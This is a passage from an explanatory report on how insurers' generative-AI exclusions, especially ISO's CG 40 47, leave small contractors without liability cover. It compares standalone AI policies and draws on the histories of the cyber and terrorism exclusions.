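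That condition is getting harder to meet. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through these policies too. Where a policy doesn't mention AI, cover may depend on the insurer. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that none of the usual policies was designed with AI in mind and that cover can vary even between policies of the same type. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes over cyber and errors and omissions claims.

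Even a broad errors and omissions policy probably wouldn't cover the heater fire. Deciding where to put a heater is ordinary site work, and an insurer would have a strong argument that it isn't a professional service. The same argument would apply to most of the everyday instructions a crew follows.

### How the options compare with CG 40 47

The table shows how much of what CG 40 47 removes each option might restore.

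| Option | Bodily injury | Property damage | Personal and advertising injury | Admitted? | Main drawback for the stucco firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSB add-on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently, where approved | Limit may be only $100,000 |
| Testudo | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Firm must keep renewing to cover later claims |
| Armilla | Probably | Yes | Mostly | Probably not | Designed for companies with their own AI systems |
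| Cowbell AI liability, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Designed for businesses that use AI agents |
| Typical cyber policy | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Varies | Excludes most physical harm |
| Contractor's errors and omissions policy | Sometimes, from professional work | Sometimes, from professional work | Sometimes | Varies | Doesn't fit ordinary site work |

The entries for cyber and errors and omissions policies describe common practice, and a particular policy may differ. "Yes" in the other rows means the seller lists that kind of claim as covered, but the policy's exclusions could still rule out a particular claim.

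### Two insurers and one accident

A contractor that buys a separate AI policy may have to make contradictory arguments to its two insurers. After the heater fire, the stucco firm would want to tell its CGL insurer that the fire was an ordinary accident, and its AI insurer that the chatbot caused it. The CGL insurer would have to prove that its exclusion applies, but the firm would have to prove that the AI policy covers the claim. If the foreman has lost the chat, the firm may be unable to do so. The CGL insurer should then pay, because it can't prove that its exclusion applies, but it may refuse until a court orders it to. Two courts could also reach opposite conclusions about the cause, leaving the firm without payment from either insurer.

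Buying both covers through one insurer doesn't entirely solve this. Jones notes that HSB handles all the AI liability claims itself, so HSB and the partner insurer could still disagree about what caused an accident.

Fenwick suggests ways to close such gaps, including custom endorsements and a "difference-in-conditions" layer, which is extra insurance that pays where another policy's terms are too narrow. It also mentions captives, which are insurance companies that businesses set up to insure themselves. A large builder could consider all of these, but a roofer with six employees wouldn't set up a captive.

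The replacement policy also has to satisfy the stucco firm's customers. The general contractor wants to be an additional insured on the firm's insurance, and a separate AI policy protects the general contractor only if it is added to that policy as well. Founder Shield doesn't list additional insured coverage among the features of Testudo's policy. An owner that asked for a CGL policy without the exclusion doesn't have to accept a separate AI policy instead.

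Replacing the excluded cover can also raise a firm's total insurance cost. Suppose the firm pays $10,000 a year for its CGL policy, the insurer adds CG 40 47 at renewal without cutting the price, and an AI policy costs $1,500. The firm now pays $11,500 for roughly the protection it used to get for $10,000. Actual prices could be very different, but a small contractor has little power to demand a discount for the cover it has lost.

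Neil Kessler, who runs the wholesale broker CRC Specialty, thinks it may take real losses to sell AI insurance (Snape, 2026). That seems especially likely for contractors, since there is little public evidence of AI-related accidents on building sites. A small firm will usually do better to ask its insurer to leave the CG 40 47 exclusion off first, and to get a quote for a separate policy only if the insurer refuses.

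## What happened after earlier exclusions for cyber and terrorism?

US insurers have removed new risks from ordinary policies before. They excluded terrorism in the months after September 2001 and, over about two decades, losses involving computers and data.

Rosanes thinks AI differs from cyber in an important way. Businesses could already buy standalone cyber insurance when ISO dealt with cyber risk in CGL policies, but contractors have no admitted standalone product to replace their AI cover. The claim about cyber insurance is true for ISO's best-known cyber exclusions, from 2014, but more doubtful for its earlier changes. The comparison also holds AI to a stricter standard, because it counts only admitted products for AI but any standalone insurance for cyber.

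### Did cyber insurance come before the exclusions?

In the mid-1990s, Steven Haase worked at an Atlanta insurance agency whose clients included a pioneer of online banking. The clients' ordinary policies provided little protection for the data they held, and no insurer wanted to cover it. A friend who ran a division of AIG mentioned that he had to create a new product that year. They launched the Internet Security Liability Policy on April 15, 1997, at an insurance convention in Honolulu, according to Insurance Journal's *What Agent Who Wrote First Cyber Policy Thinks About Cyber Insurance Now* (2018). Haase recalls that competitors were about two years behind.

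In December 2001, ISO restricted CGL cover for data. IRMI's *The 2001 ISO CGL Revision* explains that the new form defined electronic data as not tangible property, so a contractor that wiped a customer's files hadn't caused "property damage". In 2004, ISO added an outright exclusion for lost data, which, according to Rough Notes' *Electronic data exclusion*, only clarified the 2001 wording. Rough Notes also reports that ISO introduced a separate form covering lost data that year.

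Cyber policies existed before ISO's first restriction, but *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) describes a period of experiment in which insurers sold few policies, with low limits. AIG's Ty Sagalow priced an attack on a website by comparing it to a fire, and acknowledged that the result "was a complete guess". The earliest *admitted* cyber policy that researchers found in the filings of the three largest states dates from 2007.

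The August finding about AI counts only admitted policies as replacements. By that standard, cyber also seems to have had no replacement in 2001 and 2004. If surplus lines policies count, AI does have one, because Armilla began selling a standalone AI policy about nine months before ISO's exclusions took effect. That policy isn't aimed at contractors, so Rosanes is right that they are worse off. But cyber's advantage came mostly from having had more time, since the product was 17 years old by 2014.

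### The 2014 exclusions and the 2023 one

ISO introduced three data-breach endorsements on May 1, 2014. By mid-June insurers could use them in 53 of 54 jurisdictions, all but Maryland. Ron Beiderman of ISO told Insurance Journal that ISO couldn't say for certain how insurers were using the forms, if at all. A count of filings that summer would not have shown whether insurers were using the exclusions, and Trades Coverage's 2026 count has the same limitation.

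The forms excluded injury or damage arising from access to, or disclosure of, confidential information, along with related expenses such as notifying customers and monitoring their credit. Cyber policies were designed to pay for these things, so they replaced the lost coverage fairly well.

One of the three forms, CG 21 06, also had an exception that preserved coverage for some bodily injury, while CG 40 47 has no such exception. If a contractor's mistake wiped a clinic's records and a patient got the wrong drug as a result, a CGL policy with CG 21 06 might still pay.

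A closer precedent for CG 40 47 is the Cyber Incident exclusion, CG 40 35, which ISO issued with a December 2023 edition date. It excludes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury resulting from events such as a virus or unauthorised access. Karg thinks most insurers have adopted this or similar wording, but gives no figures, and warns that it may leave businesses with a gap in coverage (*In a Shifting Digital-Risk Landscape, Is Your GL Policy Leaving You Exposed?*, 2026).

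The gap exists because ordinary cyber policies usually exclude physical harm. AIG created a standalone policy for injury and damage from cyberattacks, and Hunton's *AIG Launches Cyber-BI and PD Policy* reports that AIG claimed to be the first insurer to do so. But a firm with a typical cyber policy and CG 40 35 on its CGL policy could still have no cover for physical harm if a hacker took over a crane. Its position on such harm is much the same as that of a contractor with an AI exclusion.

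### Lloyd's ends the silence

In January 2019 Britain's insurance regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, told insurers to plan how they would reduce unintended cyber exposure. Lloyd's of London followed in July, when *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) announced that every policy covering a customer's own property from January 1, 2020, had to either cover cyber losses or exclude them. Liability policies and reinsurance would follow in 2020 and 2021.

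The rule required insurers to state clearly whether they provided cover, but not to provide it, so an insurer could comply by excluding everything. Under a similar rule for AI, contractors would not have to argue over whether a policy that doesn't mention AI covers it. It might also speed up the exclusions, because insurers that would otherwise have left their policies unchanged would have to choose whether to cover AI.

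### Prices after the ransomware losses

For years cyber insurance was very profitable. In 2018 the median US insurer's claims costs were 35% of its cyber premiums, against 62% for property and casualty insurance generally, according to a report by the broker Aon that Woods and Wolff cite. Then criminals turned to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Claims costs on standalone cyber policies reached 72% of premiums in 2020 and were still 65% in 2021, the rating agency Fitch told Insurance Journal (2022). AIG's were about 131% in 2021.

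Insurers raised prices sharply. Marsh's *Global Insurance Market Index* shows US cyber prices up 130% in the last quarter of 2021, and Marsh reported an average increase of 110% for the first quarter of 2022. The Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers (2022) found an average rise of only 34.3% for the last quarter of 2021. Marsh has many large clients, which may explain some of the difference.

Customers also got less cover for their money. In the Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers' *Q4 2021 P/C Market Survey*, brokers reported lower limits, caps on ransomware cover and higher deductibles. More and more insurers refused to quote without proof of multi-factor authentication.

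These increases account for much of the market's growth. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) shows US insurers' cyber premiums rising 75%, from $2.75 billion in 2020 to $4.83 billion in 2021, while the number of policies fell by almost 7%. The average premium therefore rose from about $685 to $1,290. Total premiums reached $7.26 billion in 2022 and have changed little since. They were $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026), and most of that year's increase came from one insurer moving existing business to a US company. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row.

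The losses also moved the market away from admitted insurers. According to the NAIC, their share of US insurers' cyber premiums fell from 73% in 2019 to 39% in 2024 because surplus lines premiums grew sevenfold. Cyber insurance has existed for almost 30 years, and most of the premiums now go to surplus lines insurers, so businesses may be wrong to wait for an admitted standalone AI policy.

### How many small businesses buy cyber cover?

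Most don't. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, reproduce estimates by the reinsurer Swiss Re for North America and Europe:

| Firm's annual revenue | Share buying cyber insurance |
|---|---|
| Below $10 million | 5–10% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 10–20% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 40–50% |
| Above $1 billion | 60–70% |

Other sources give higher figures, but they measure different things. In the US survey *Small Business Cybersecurity*, 21% of owners counted cyber insurance as part of their plan for responding to an attack. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Insurance* (2021) reports that 47% of one large broker's clients bought it in 2020, up from 26% in 2016. Salivio's *Cyber insurance now common among North American SMBs* (2026) describes a survey of organisations with at least 25 devices, which would leave out many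 roofers. Insureon (2026), an online insurance agency for small businesses, says adoption among its customers grew 50% from 2023 to 2025, but that doesn't show what share of them had coverage.

Much of the cyber cover that firms do have is limited. According to the NAIC, endorsements to other policies made up 55% of US cyber policies in 2024 but only 4% of premiums. The average premium for each was roughly $120 a year. *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* (2026) reports that admitted insurers mostly sell cyber cover in this form. HSB's AI add-on, which has low limits, follows the same model.

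### Terrorism after September 2001

Before the attacks of September 11, US commercial policies generally covered terrorism without mentioning it or charging for it. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, then began to exclude terrorism as their contracts came up for renewal, and insurers didn't want to carry the risk alone. ISO drafted exclusions, and by early 2002 regulators in 45 states had approved them.

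Unlike CG 40 47, ISO's terrorism exclusion for liability policies had a threshold. It generally applied only if an attack caused more than $25 million of insured damage, killed or seriously injured at least 50 people, or involved nuclear, biological or chemical materials. Insurers were protecting themselves against catastrophe, so they could still cover isolated losses such as a small bombing.

Hardly any replacement cover existed at first, and what there was cost a lot. Commercial insurance premiums in general were already rising, and the average increase peaked at 28.5% in the last quarter of 2001, according to the Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers. Lenders often require insurance on the buildings they finance, so the shortage affected construction too. The Real Estate Roundtable, an industry lobby, counted more than $15 billion of stalled or cancelled projects in 2002, though it wanted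 federal help and so had a reason to look for a large number.

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. The Act voided existing exclusions for the attacks it covered and required commercial insurers to offer terrorism coverage on much the same terms as their other policies. If a customer declined it, the insurer could exclude terrorism again.

In return, the government shares large losses. An insurer first pays a deductible, now 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the government pays 80% of the rest. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums has $700 million of losses from an attack. It pays the first $200 million and $100 million of the remaining $500 million, and the government pays the other $400 million. The program applies only when the industry's losses exceed $200 million, and it doesn't cover losses above $100 billion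 a year. Congress meant it to last three years but has kept extending it. The 2019 extension runs through the end of 2027.

Many businesses declined terrorism cover at first. Among Marsh's clients, 27% bought it for their property in 2003, 49% in 2004 and 58% in 2005, and the share then settled at around 60%. Those clients are mostly midsize and large companies, so the figures are weak evidence about small contractors. The Act also did not end every argument about wording. PropertyCasualty360's *Revised Coverage Forms Ring in the New Year* (2012) warns that a broader war exclusion in the CGL form could conceivably apply to injuries from another terrorist attack.

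### How AI compares

| | Cyber | Terrorism | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did replacement cover exist first? | Yes, though at first probably only from surplus lines insurers | Hardly | Barely, and little of it suits contractors |
| Is the loss easy to separate from ordinary accidents? | Usually | Almost always | Often not |
| Are losses correlated? | Yes, through shared technology | Yes, because one attack can hit many customers | Possibly, but less so for building accidents |
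| Did government step in? | British regulators demanded clarity, but Congress created no cyber program | Yes, in 2002 | No comparable program |

Correlated losses were the strongest reason for government to help with terrorism insurance, because one attack could bankrupt an insurer. Congress has also considered whether that help extends to cyber, and had GAO study how the terrorism program might apply to attacks on critical infrastructure (GAO 2021).

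Lyons argues that AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims, and gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective products. That risk applies more to a factory than to a contractor such as a stucco firm. The vision system, like a crack-detecting camera, may also fall outside ISO's definition of generative AI.

The duty to offer cover is the part of the 2002 Act that would help contractors. A similar rule for AI would require the stucco firm's insurer to quote a price for a policy without CG 40 47. The government would seldom need to share the cost of a $1.4 million fire. But Congress acted on terrorism when lenders and developers were complaining loudly about a shortage of cover, and the AI exclusions have produced no comparable complaints so far.

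### AI as one step in an ordinary accident

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that generative AI losses are harder to separate from other losses than terrorism or cyber losses are. A terrorist attack is a distinct event, and the Treasury Secretary decides whether it counts under the 2002 Act. A cyberattack can be harder to identify, but it usually leaves evidence that someone broke into a system or that a virus ran. An insurer can therefore exclude either one and still cover unrelated losses, such as those from a badly built wall.

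Generative AI has no such boundary. Fenwick notes that AI risk may be more diffuse than cyber risk because it can arise from employees' everyday work and from suppliers' tools. A chatbot's answer can contribute to an ordinary building accident, so an AI exclusion gives an insurer a reason to ask about chatbots every time a wall collapses. Cyber exclusions did not normally require anyone investigating such an accident to ask about hackers.

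This also makes the lost cover harder to sell back separately. An insurer can price terrorism on its own because the customer either suffers an attack or doesn't. To price AI on its own, the insurer has to separate the risk of a wall falling on jobs that involve a chatbot from the same risk on other jobs, and the customer may not know in advance which jobs will involve one.

Small firms' reluctance to buy cyber insurance is therefore a more worrying precedent than it first appears. A roofer without cyber cover still has a CGL policy that pays when a tile falls on someone, but a roofer whose CGL policy includes CG 40 47 may be uninsured for that injury if it doesn't buy an AI policy.
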